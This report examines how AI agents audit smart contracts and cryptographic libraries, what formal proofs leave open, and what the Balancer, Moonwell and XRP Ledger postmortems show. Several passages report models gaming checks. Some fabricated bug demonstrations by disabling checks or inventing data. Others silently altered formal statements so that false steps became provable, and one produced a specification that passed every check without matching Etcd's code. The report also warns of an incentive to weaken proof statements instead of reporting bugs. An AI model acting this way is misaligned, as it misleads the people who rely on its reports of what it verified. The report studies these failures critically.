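
### Serious bugs that the auditors had missed

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the original auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium, which raises the known total from 61 to 77. The auditors found 79% of these 77 bugs, and the agents together found 62%. For medium-severity bugs alone, the figures are 74% and 55%, a much smaller gap than the first table suggests.

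This comparison favours the agents because it combines many agent setups but only one human team per project. But it may undercount what the agents found, since Dedaub reviewed only the ten most severe findings from each agent on each project.

The auditors and the agents probably both missed some serious bugs. The agents found 52% of the bugs that the auditors had reported. If the 16 new bugs they found were also 52% of those that the auditors had missed, another 14 or 15 would remain. The number remaining could be higher, because bugs that people overlook are probably harder than average for agents to find too.

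On average, 4.5 of an agent's ten most severe findings on a project matched something in the human report, and about 1.1 were new serious bugs. These matches probably include minor bugs or several findings about the same bug, because all the agents together found only four of the reported serious bugs per project.

The agents rated the remaining four or so findings as low-severity or informational. Such ratings are unreliable, as *On the Shoulders of Giants* found that models frequently rate lower-risk flaws too severely, and an inflated rating can push a more serious finding out of the top ten. Mansouri gives no false-alarm rate, and his breakdown has no category for findings that looked severe but turned out to be wrong, although these were common in the tests described earlier.

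All eight audits date from before Dedaub's auditors used AI, so the test compares people alone with AI alone. Dedaub's *Smart Contract Audits* now advertises a process that combines two or more senior researchers with AI, fuzzing and over 100 programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. With this process, the firm's auditors might catch some of the 16 missed bugs. The test didn't measure how many bugs people and AI find together, which matters more to a client choosing an audit now.

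### Contamination and the firm's own interest

Dedaub has published more than 160 of its audit reports. If any of the eight are among them, contamination could account for some of the improvement since June.

Two results suggest that the agents weren't simply recalling the reports. The agents missed most of the medium-severity bugs, which a model that had memorised a whole report would have found as readily as the critical ones. They also found 16 new bugs that were not in the reports. Contamination could still have helped with the worst bugs, which tend to be discussed more elsewhere.

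Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI can't replace them. It also chose the projects and decided which of the new findings were real. However, it reported that its own auditors had missed 16 serious bugs, which is unflattering to the firm.

### Finding some bugs and clearing a contract for release

Mansouri concludes that AI agents can't audit a smart contract on their own, and explains this by comparing audits with bug bounties, in which projects pay outsiders who report flaws. A bounty hunter needs to find only one serious bug, in any project, and AI can already do much of that work. An auditor has to look for every bug in one particular project and then assess whether it is ready to deploy.

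A rough calculation suggests that finding one serious bug in a project is much easier than finding them all. The six Solidity projects averaged nearly four serious bugs each. Suppose a project has exactly four, and an agent has a 45% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The agent will find at least one bug in 91% of such projects but all four in only 4%. Even with a 73% chance per bug, the combined score of all the setups, it will find all four in only 28%.

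An attacker is in the same position as the bounty hunter. Gao and colleagues quote OpenZeppelin co-founder Manuel Aráoz's point that defenders have to fix every bug while an attacker needs only one. An agent that misses half the serious bugs can therefore be very useful to a thief, but a report of no bugs from that agent is weak evidence that a contract is safe.

Human audits don't guarantee safety either. Dedaub says an audit certifies the code as reviewed on a given date, and recommends a new review after any material upgrade. The disclaimer in the Ebisu report is more cautious, giving no warranty of the code's security and warning that the audit alone is not enough to assess the contract's correctness. For high-value contracts, Dedaub recommends several independent audits, a public bug bounty and continuous monitoring.

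## Cryptographic code and the translation of requirements into proofs

Dedaub's auditors can check ordinary use of a contract only if the client supplies a complete specification. Reviewers of cryptographic code usually have one already, because most algorithms come from a research paper or a standard that states the mathematical conditions the code must enforce.

Code that omits one of these conditions often runs normally, because many of the conditions exist to stop cheating and ordinary tests use honestly generated data. The flawed KZG check in Ethereum's client software, for example, accepted every valid proof. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic systems, describes a flaw in Orchard, which hides payment details in the Zcash cryptocurrency. Testing and auditing missed the flaw for four years after Orchard's launch in 2022, until a security researcher found it using one of Anthropic's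 models.

### Seven bugs in CIRCL

CIRCL is an experimental cryptography library from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven bugs that language models found in it for the security firm zkSecurity. The firm first ran models with a simple prompt, then with written instructions from its experts. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the bugs and GPT-5.3 found one. The firm's audit agent, zkao, later found the seventh. Cloudflare has fixed all seven.

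| What the code did wrong | Model's severity rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded large numbers when dividing a signing key among several people | Critical | Low |
| Let the person making a proof choose its security level | High | Low |
| Didn't check that the messages under a combined signature were all different | Medium | High |
| Dropped the minus sign from numbers used in a proof | High | Low |
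| Accepted a missing secret key in a mode that requires one | Medium | Medium |
| Miscalculated when combining several people's parts of a signature | High | Medium |
| Gave one side of an "and" condition the whole secret | Critical | Critical |

The last bug was in a type of encryption where the sender sets a policy for who can read a message, such as "works in the USA and in the finance department". A key should open the message if and only if its holder satisfies the policy. To enforce an "and", the code splits a secret number into two parts that add up to it, and neither part may reveal the secret by itself. If the secret is 100, the parts might be 37 and 63. CIRCL's code generated a random part but discarded it, so it would have split 100 into 100 and 0. Anyone who met the first condition therefore had the whole secret.

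The parts still added up to 100, so authorized users could read their messages and a test of normal use would pass. The bug also affected policies without an "and", because the library wraps every policy in another "and" whose first condition all keys satisfy. Any key from the same authority could therefore open any message. Chaliasos and Pham say many models detect the discarded number but classify it as merely untidy code, whereas zkao worked out the consequences.

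The signature bug was in threshold RSA, which splits a signing key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. Combining their contributions involves fractions, and the result is guaranteed to be a whole number only if the code multiplies before it divides. When people 1, 3 and 5 out of five sign together, one step should calculate 120 × 15 ÷ 8 = 225. CIRCL divided first, rounded 15 ÷ 8 down to 1, and got 120. For people 1, 2 and 3, every division is exact, so a test using only those three would miss the bug.

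Before reporting each bug, people at zkSecurity confirmed that the finding was technically correct, checked whether anyone could exploit it, and simplified the model's demonstration program where necessary. Cloudflare then assessed the seven bugs itself and paid bounties for most of them.

Some of these bugs are harder to spot without the specification than others. An experienced programmer would be suspicious of rounding in cryptographic code without having read a paper, but code that accepts two identical messages under a combined signature looks normal to someone who doesn't know the rule against it. zkSecurity's comparison varied the expert instructions, so it doesn't measure how much access to the papers and standards would help.

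### A condition missing from OpenVM

OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). It runs a program and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. The prover, who produces the proof, may be dishonest, so the program has to check any value the prover supplies.

Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report a missing check in OpenVM's pairing library. Many signature and proof systems, including those that use KZG commitments, rely on pairing equations. The full calculation takes too much computation to run inside the zkVM, so OpenVM uses a shortcut from a paper by Novakovic and Eagen. The prover supplies extra numbers, and the library checks an equation that takes less computation. According to Theorem 3 of their paper, the shortcut is valid only if one of these numbers, the scaling factor, meets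 a specific condition.

A simpler problem shows why the condition matters. Suppose a prover wants to show that 9 is a perfect square, and the check is whether 9 times a scaling factor is a perfect square. With a scaling factor of 4, the result is 36, which is 6 squared, so 9 passes. This check works only if the scaling factor must also be a perfect square. Otherwise, a prover could "show" that 35 is a perfect square by using 35 as the scaling factor.

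In OpenVM, the condition is that three of the scaling factor's six components are zero. The code didn't check this, so a dishonest prover could get any false pairing equation accepted and forge signatures or proofs that depended on it. Honest provers supply a valid scaling factor, so ordinary tests would pass. OpenVM also had a slower routine that did the full calculation, but it never ran when the shortcut reported success.

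zkao's report came with a small working demonstration, and a quick review by zkSecurity's staff was enough to show that the bug was worth reporting. OpenVM's maintainers rated it critical and added the three comparisons in version 1.6.0. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), gives it a severity of 8.7 out of 10. The flaw affected only programs that used the pairing library, not OpenVM's own proof system.

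This is a clear mismatch between code and a written specification, since the function relies on Theorem 3 but doesn't enforce its condition. zkao found it with a procedure that compares the implementation with the academic literature. Two generations of Claude and OpenAI models had already reviewed OpenVM without zkao. The models made valid observations and rated several as critical or high, but none was exploitable. But zkao also manages information between its agents differently and ran for more than nine and a half hours, so the comparison with the literature may not be the main reason it succeeded.

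### What the models got wrong

The models rated four of the seven CIRCL bugs as more severe than Cloudflare did, and one as less severe. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that severity is hard to judge for a library because it depends on the programs that use it, which the model has no access to. Cloudflare's ratings have a similar limitation, since they reflect the risk to its own services. Cloudflare gave a low rating to the bug that let a prover choose the security level, although that bug defeats the proof's purpose.

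The models also had trouble relating bugs to each other. The code for combining signatures had a second, unrelated error, which made numbers overflow with about 21 people. The model reported both errors as a single finding without explaining how they were related.

zkSecurity first tried to automate its checking of bug reports by having a model write a program that demonstrated each bug, assuming that the bug was real if the program worked. But the models often wrote programs that appeared to demonstrate nonexistent bugs, by changing helper functions, turning off checks or substituting invented data. Checking these programs took longer than checking the original reports. Neuroforger, the smart contract tool described earlier, reduces this problem because a person writes the test.

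zkSecurity has scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over 1,000 possible bugs, and its experts can't check them fast enough. The two accounts cover only confirmed bugs, so they don't give a precision. Nobody knows how many bugs the models missed either. zkSecurity sells zkao, so it also has an interest in publicising its successes.

The choice of model affected the results, but not consistently. Opus 4.6 found most of the CIRCL bugs, while GPT-5.3 mainly confirmed them. A few weeks later, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the roles had reversed.

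### Tools and proofs for the Miden virtual machine

Trail of Bits used agents differently in its review of Miden, another zkVM. Miden's core library has cryptographic routines written in a new assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to the machine's basic operations. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack without naming them, which makes the code hard to follow. Few tools existed for reading it, and the firm had six months before the review, so it had agents build some.

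Dahlgren describes how the agents built an editor extension for navigating the code, a program that scans it for suspicious patterns, and a decompiler that turns it into a more readable form. The decompiler took the most work, with more than 100 AI-generated changes over several months. Claude planned and wrote it, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random selection of routines and compared the results with the originals. The team limited the decompiler to a part of the language it could translate correctly.

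The tools helped find real security flaws. In one, the code used a value from the prover without validating it, much as in OpenVM. This could have let a dishonest prover forge Falcon signatures and steal money from Miden's account holders.

The agents also used Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a program can check, to model how Miden executes instructions. This led to 95 machine-checked proofs that routines making up a large part of the core library are correct. The informal proofs in Anthropic's 21-bug experiment had no such check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and they have to try again. But the checker can't verify that the Lean model behaves like the real Miden, so a mistake in the model could make a valid proof irrelevant.

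### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. All the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had small test programs that feed them inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB causes a failure, whereas a fuzzer can try only some of those inputs.

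EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the property requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long. Nobody has to read all of this, because a program checks it.

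According to OpenNET, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. The bugs included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and some logic errors.

The main property is nearly the same for every library and describes little of what each one is meant to do. The faulty `late_fee` function would satisfy it, because the function never crashes on sensible input. These proofs are therefore good evidence that models can now do formal verification on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they can compare code with prose.

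Two smaller results are more relevant. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, the written standard for zlib's data format. The researchers also generated an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. When they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Such a comparison can reveal mistakes in the formal description of Python, which the proof assumes is correct.

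The proofs don't cover problems with multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading other code as the program starts or runs) or faulty hardware. They also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86, which most PCs use. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

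Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that one still has to trust the formal models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. He recommends naming the properties proved about a program instead of just calling it "formally verified".

### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof shows that code meets a formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether the statement says what the prose meant. For members aged 65 or over, the library's rules have at least two reasonable formal versions, depending on whether the maximum or the discount comes first:

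```text
fee = min(0.20 × days, 5) / 2
fee = min(0.20 × days / 2, 5)
```

A programmer could write a function that follows either version and prove it correct. If the library meant the other one, the proof would still be valid, but some older members would pay the wrong fee.

A statement can also be too weak. One could prove that the original `late_fee` never returns a negative fee for a book that is zero or more days late, even though the function has the wrong age limit and no maximum.

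*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a subtler example from the benchmark FaithformBench. The benchmark gave a model trained to write formal mathematics a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct result is 45). The model's formal version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained models in that benchmark silently changed statements like this, and the models that translated correct statements best did it most.

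Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in arguing that this work needs experts. But anyone can check the example. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of reporting a bug.

Some proofs rest on assumptions that a user could easily overlook. The Ethereum Foundation lists several in the formal verification of SP1, another zkVM. For example, the proofs apply only when a memory protection feature is turned off. The researchers also assumed that certain memory permission checks always succeed, because their tool couldn't handle a loop in the code.

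Bugs can also occur in the code around a verified program. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) reports three bugs in the component that supplies random values to a formally verified part of a zkVM. One let a prover reuse an old proof with different public data. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs depend on when they run.

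### Translating prose into TLA+

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, June 2026) tested the translation step on its own. Thirty models translated prose into TLA+, a formal notation for describing how a system can change from one step to the next. Amazon has used TLA+ since 2011 to check its cloud services. The prose came from the comments in published TLA+ files, 26 of which made up the test set.

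One program checked whether each result was valid TLA+. A model checker then explored every state a small version of the described system could reach, looking for violations of the stated properties. With the best prompt for each check, 26.6% of the results were valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed the model checker.

These percentages cover only the 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They included versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, some of them very small. Results varied widely between models. One 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed the model checker on 54% of the tasks and accounted for a quarter of all the passes. The researchers tested the five proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) with only one of the four prompts. Newer models have since replaced all five.

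Bisharat and colleagues report that only one prompt led to any passes, but this may be weak evidence for comparing the prompts. According to a note in the paper, the other three scored zero because of conflicting directories and missing files. Some translations from those three prompts might have passed if the checker had been able to run them properly.

Passing the model checker also doesn't mean that a translation is faithful, although Bisharat and colleagues call passing "semantic correctness". A description of the library's rules that left out the senior discount could pass if none of the stated properties mentioned the discount. The 8.6% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of translations that are faithful.

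Newer evidence suggests that models now have more trouble describing code accurately than writing valid notation. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models describe existing code in TLA+. Leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether the description matched the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

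They also cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of the translations, 89.5% were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. An agent can correct its syntax by running a checker, but no checker can compare a formal statement with what its author meant. A second model can attempt that comparison, but in another study they cite, models used as judges missed a quarter of the faults in formal statements about programs.

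People can make the comparison themselves if the statements are short enough to read. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to write most of the Lean version of a paper on a cryptographic protocol. They warn that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper, so they published a document to help people compare the two. Their company, Succinct, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and statements was harder than writing the proofs.

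The work also exposed an error in the prose, where the researchers had claimed that one of their protocols was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. The protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge, meaning that it can reveal a negligible amount more. According to Succinct, the difference doesn't matter in practical implementations.

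## What postmortems of deployed systems show

According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), a verification firm proved two properties of the stable pools in Balancer V2, an exchange built from smart contracts, in 2022. The proofs showed that customers' shares in a pool could never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody could create new shares unless the pool's assets also grew. Three years later, attackers drained some of these pools through a rounding error that neither property covered.

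Postmortems, or accounts of past failures, describe flaws that got through a real development process. But many of the people who write them have reputations to defend. For example, three of the firms that have explained the Balancer loss had audited parts of Balancer's code.

### A rounding assumption in Balancer V2

Each Balancer pool holds several tokens and prices trades with a formula. The code keeps a limited number of digits, so it often has to round, and the usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. Otherwise customers could gain a little on each trade at the expense of the people who supplied the tokens.

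The code broke this rule when a customer asked for an exact amount of a token. Before working out the payment, it converted that amount with an exchange rate and rounded the result down, so the pool charged for slightly less than the customer received. According to Certora, the code should have rounded up.

Suppose the rate is 1.05 and the code rounds down to whole units. Converting 1,000,010 gives 1,050,010.5, and dropping the half makes no practical difference. But converting 10 gives 10.5, and dropping the half loses almost 5%. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that an error of one unit may look insignificant when a fuzzer finds it, yet be profitable to exploit in a pool with little money and particular settings.

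Balancer's developers knew about the rounding. In a comment in the function, they wrote that the right direction could differ between tokens, but that the code always rounded the same way because "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In one version of the comment, they also wrote that there would be no rounding error unless a developer replaced the function that supplies the conversion factor.

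Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, trace how that condition stopped holding. In the original pools, the factor only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, so the rounding did no harm. In July 2021 the developers added a pool type whose factor also included an exchange rate. In September they made the same change in the pools that attackers later targeted. Brener and colleagues say the extra condition comes from an earlier version of the comment, but the condition still appears in the copy of the code that Certora prints.

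Four firms had reviewed parts of Balancer V2. OpenZeppelin's two audits in 2021 covered pools in which the condition held. Brener and colleagues write that the developers added the vulnerable pools after the audit, but by their own dates, one vulnerable type was added during the second audit and the July type five weeks before it began. None of the vulnerable pools was in scope.

Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw. In April 2021 its fuzzer found similar rounding errors elsewhere in the code, and the firm wrote Balancer a guide to managing them. In October it reviewed another pool type and reported a problem with how those pools used a shared math library. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding, so it marked the finding "undetermined severity" and recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every operation. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that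 attackers later drained, but that review did not cover the library. Trail of Bits now says the attackers used the same vulnerability it had reported in 2021.

The three audit firms' accounts broadly agree on the cause. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) identifies it as a loss of precision in the pool's central calculation, and notes that Balancer's official preliminary report confirmed this diagnosis. None of the three accounts mentions a language model writing or reviewing the faulty code, which dates from 2021.

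Estimates of the loss range from just over $100 million to $128 million, the figure that the security firm Cyvers gave Bloomberg for *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). Balancer Labs, the company that developed the exchange, is shutting down. *On the Future of Balancer*, a post on the project's forum, gives the legal exposure from the attack as one reason.

### A missing step in Moonwell's price feed

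Moonwell is a lending service whose borrowers put up tokens as collateral. On 15 February 2026, an update caused Moonwell to use the wrong price for one of these tokens, cbETH, which represents a deposit of ether, Ethereum's currency. Rekt's *Moonwell* describes the code change and the reviews in detail. It is weaker evidence than the Balancer accounts because its authors are anonymous and it is not Moonwell's own postmortem, although it lists Moonwell among its sources.

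One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To price it in dollars, Moonwell had to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether, which was then a little under $2,000. The new configuration left out the multiplication, so a token worth about $2,200 was priced at $1.12.

Loans secured by cbETH suddenly seemed to have almost no collateral. Automated programs seized the collateral, as the service's rules allowed, leaving Moonwell with about $1.78 million in unpaid loans. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports 181 affected users. The firm that manages Moonwell's risk noticed within four minutes and restricted new borrowing, but correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

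GitHub's AI tool Copilot reviewed all four files in the change and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's members passed it with 99.1% of the votes cast. None of them caught the missing multiplication. The tests checked that each price was above zero, which $1.12 satisfies, but they didn't compare it with the market price.

Much of the public discussion blamed a language model because the record of the change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the faulty code to Claude in its headline and summary. The co-author line shows that Claude helped with the change, but not that it wrote the faulty configuration.

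Rekt lists Claude's contributions as stricter handling of negative prices, a way to avoid deploying the same component twice, and the removal of an unused import. The missing multiplication isn't on that list, yet Rekt concludes that Claude made the error. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that Claude worked on the change without flagging the mistake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and instead criticised the testing.

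### A check that stopped too early in the XRP Ledger

The XRP Ledger is a blockchain whose users can change its rules through amendments. An amendment takes effect only if enough validators, the trusted computers that confirm transactions, vote for it. One amendment, Batch, would let people submit several transactions as a single package.

XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026) is the developers' account of a flaw in Batch. Transactions inside a Batch package are deliberately unsigned. Instead, the package has a list of signers, and the software must confirm that each of them authorised it. But when the code reached a signer with a valid key and an account that didn't exist yet, it approved the package without checking the remaining signers.

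The same mistake is easy to make in the library from the earlier examples. Suppose a group may borrow a projector only if every member has a valid card, except that new members don't need one yet:

```python
def group_may_borrow(members):
    for member in members:
        if member.is_new:
            return True
        if not member.card_is_valid:
            return False
    return True
```

The programmer meant to excuse the new member and move on to the next person, which Python does with `continue`. But `return True` approves the whole group, even if someone later in the list has an expired card. Tests pass if every group in them has valid cards, or if the new member always comes last.

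A flaw in the XRP Ledger's proposed Batch amendment would have let a thief spend money from other people's accounts without their keys. Nobody lost money, because validators were still voting on the amendment and it had not taken effect. Pranamya Keshkamat and the security company Cantina AI reported the flaw on 19 February 2026. Engineers at Ripple, which later commissioned a review of the code, reproduced it, and validators began voting against the amendment that evening. An emergency release four days later blocked Batch from taking effect.

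XRPL Labs credits the discovery to Keshkamat and Apex, which it calls an autonomous AI security tool. Keshkamat and Apex found the flaw by examining the code without running it (static analysis). XRPL Labs doesn't say which model Apex uses, how much of the work Keshkamat did, or whether the tool received any design documents. It also doesn't suggest that a model wrote the faulty code.

The report also does not name the people who reviewed Batch before February. Halborn (2026) examined the corrected version from 27 March to 7 April and found only three minor points. Halborn calls this a "re-audit", which suggests that an earlier audit had missed the flaw. According to ThreatCluster's *XRP Ledger Revives Vulnerable Features Amid Security Concerns* (2026), the developers plan to bring Batch back in version 3.3.0, but it had no majority among validators as of 1 August.

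### What a comparison of text and code could have caught

The three flaws differ in what anyone had written down about the correct behaviour.

| Incident | State of the specification | What a comparison could have found |
|---|---|---|
| XRP Ledger | A clear rule that the code broke | The flaw itself |
| Moonwell | No known written rule for this price | Little, unless someone first supplied a rule |
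| Balancer | A written assumption that was wrong | A broken condition in a comment, but not the size of the danger |

The XRP Ledger flaw is the closest to a plain mismatch between specification and code. The rule fits in one sentence, and a reviewer who followed the loop with that rule in mind would see that some signers go unchecked. But the flaw is weak evidence that specifications help, because a reviewer would know without one that strangers shouldn't be able to spend users' money. A reviewer might also suspect any loop that returns success before it has finished. XRPL Labs plans to have its analysis tools flag that pattern, which requires no knowledge of Batch.

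The general rule also leaves open how the check should treat an account that doesn't exist yet, and the error was in the code for that case. XRPL Labs is adding comments and automatic checks that specify the expected behaviour for such accounts.

Moonwell's rule was also simple. The reported price should be the price in dollars. Rekt mentions no document that described the calculation, and a reviewer who had only the code would have to know that cbETH is first priced in ether. A rule such as "stop if a price is far from the market" would have caught the error without anyone understanding the calculation. Moonwell had good reason to adopt such a rule, because in November 2025 it had lost $3.7 million when a feed valued one token at more than 1.6 million ether.

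Comparing the new feed with Moonwell's feeds for similar tokens, as LogicScan does with contracts, might also have caught the mistake. If those feeds included the multiplication, its absence from the new one would have stood out. However, LogicScan was built to find missing checks in functions, and this mistake was in a configuration.

Balancer is the hardest case. A model that compared the function with its comment would have found that they agreed, since the code always rounded the same way, as described. Months later, developers replaced the function covered by the comment's warning, and their code, in other files, did not match the comment's condition. Finding this mismatch requires rechecking old comments whenever related code changes.

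Even then, the checker would have found only that a rounding error was possible. Someone also had to question whether its effect was really "minimal", and a specification that calls it minimal misleads the reader. Trail of Bits had reached about this point in October 2021.

A better specification could have made that question testable. Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back should never leave the customer with more than before, and no operation should reduce the value of a share in the pool. Balancer's *Rounding*, part of the version 3 documentation, now says that such a round trip never yields a gain. It also gives the rounding direction for each kind of trade, deposit and withdrawal.

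Trail of Bits considers the usual rule, that rounding must favour the pool, too simple because it applies to one calculation at a time, while harm can build up over a series of operations. The firm recommends that projects write down every rounding invariant, argue informally why the code satisfies it, and then test them all by fuzzing.

### Claims made with hindsight

After a large theft, anyone can give the old code to a current model and see whether it finds the flaw. A success is some evidence that an AI audit would have prevented the loss, but it is far from proof.

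One reason is contamination. Several firms published detailed explanations of the Balancer flaw within days, some of which included the faulty lines and why they were wrong. A model trained since then may have these explanations in its training data, and an agent with internet access can look them up.

The tester also knows where to look, and it is hard to keep this knowledge out of the test. Mikko Ohtamaa, who doubted that Claude was to blame for the Moonwell loss, gave Claude the same code change and asked it to "check what oracle address is incorrect and why". An oracle is a source of outside data such as prices. Ohtamaa thus told Claude that the change contained an error involving an oracle, and he ended the question by saying that the result was a wrong ether rate. A reviewer would have known none of this before the update. As Rekt quotes him, Ohtamaa concluded that Moonwell's tests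 should have checked whether the price was sensible, not that Claude would have prevented the loss.

Testers can give hints in less obvious ways. Submitting one contract instead of the whole project already reveals a good deal about where the flaw is. A tester can also repeat the run until the flaw turns up, or try several prompts and publish the one that worked. Even in Peng and colleagues' test on recent incidents, the agents searched only contracts that attackers were known to have exploited.

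The attacks on Balancer show how much it helps to know that a flaw exists. Certora examined Balancer V2 in 2022 and missed a flaw that was in the code for more than four years. In November 2025, Certora identified the cause within three hours of the first attack, when it knew there was a flaw and had the attackers' transactions to study. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, reports that Certora and Balancer then rescued about $4.1 million from other vulnerable pools that outsiders had not yet exploited.

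These demonstrations also rarely count false alarms. A scanner that flagged half of all functions at random would "catch" about half of all past exploits, and its owner could truthfully report each one. To judge the claim, readers need to know how many other warnings the tool gave on the same code and how highly it ranked the real one, because a developer in 2021 would have had to pick that warning out of the list and decide it was worth fixing.

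A report dated before the incident avoids most of these problems, since nobody could have tailored it to the outcome. Each of the three incidents has at least one such report.

Human auditors at Trail of Bits found the rounding problem in October 2021, years before the theft, but their finding did not prevent it. The finding concerned a different type of pool, however, so the firm's statement that this was the same vulnerability depends partly on what it learned after the audit.

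Dated records show that Copilot reviewed Moonwell's faulty change before it took effect and missed the error. This is evidence of how an AI review performed under ordinary conditions, when nobody had told the tool that anything was wrong. One review can't show what models in general would have found, especially when the model and its instructions are unknown. Companies have little reason to publish such misses, and this one is public only because the project's code and reviews are open.

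The strongest evidence in favour of AI is the report on the XRP Ledger. A person and an AI tool, Apex, together found a critical, previously unreported error in released software and reported it before Batch took effect. The ledger's own developers confirmed the flaw and the date of the report, so readers don't have to rely on the company that sells the tool. XRPL Labs describes only this one finding, so its account can't establish how often Apex misses such errors or raises false alarms.
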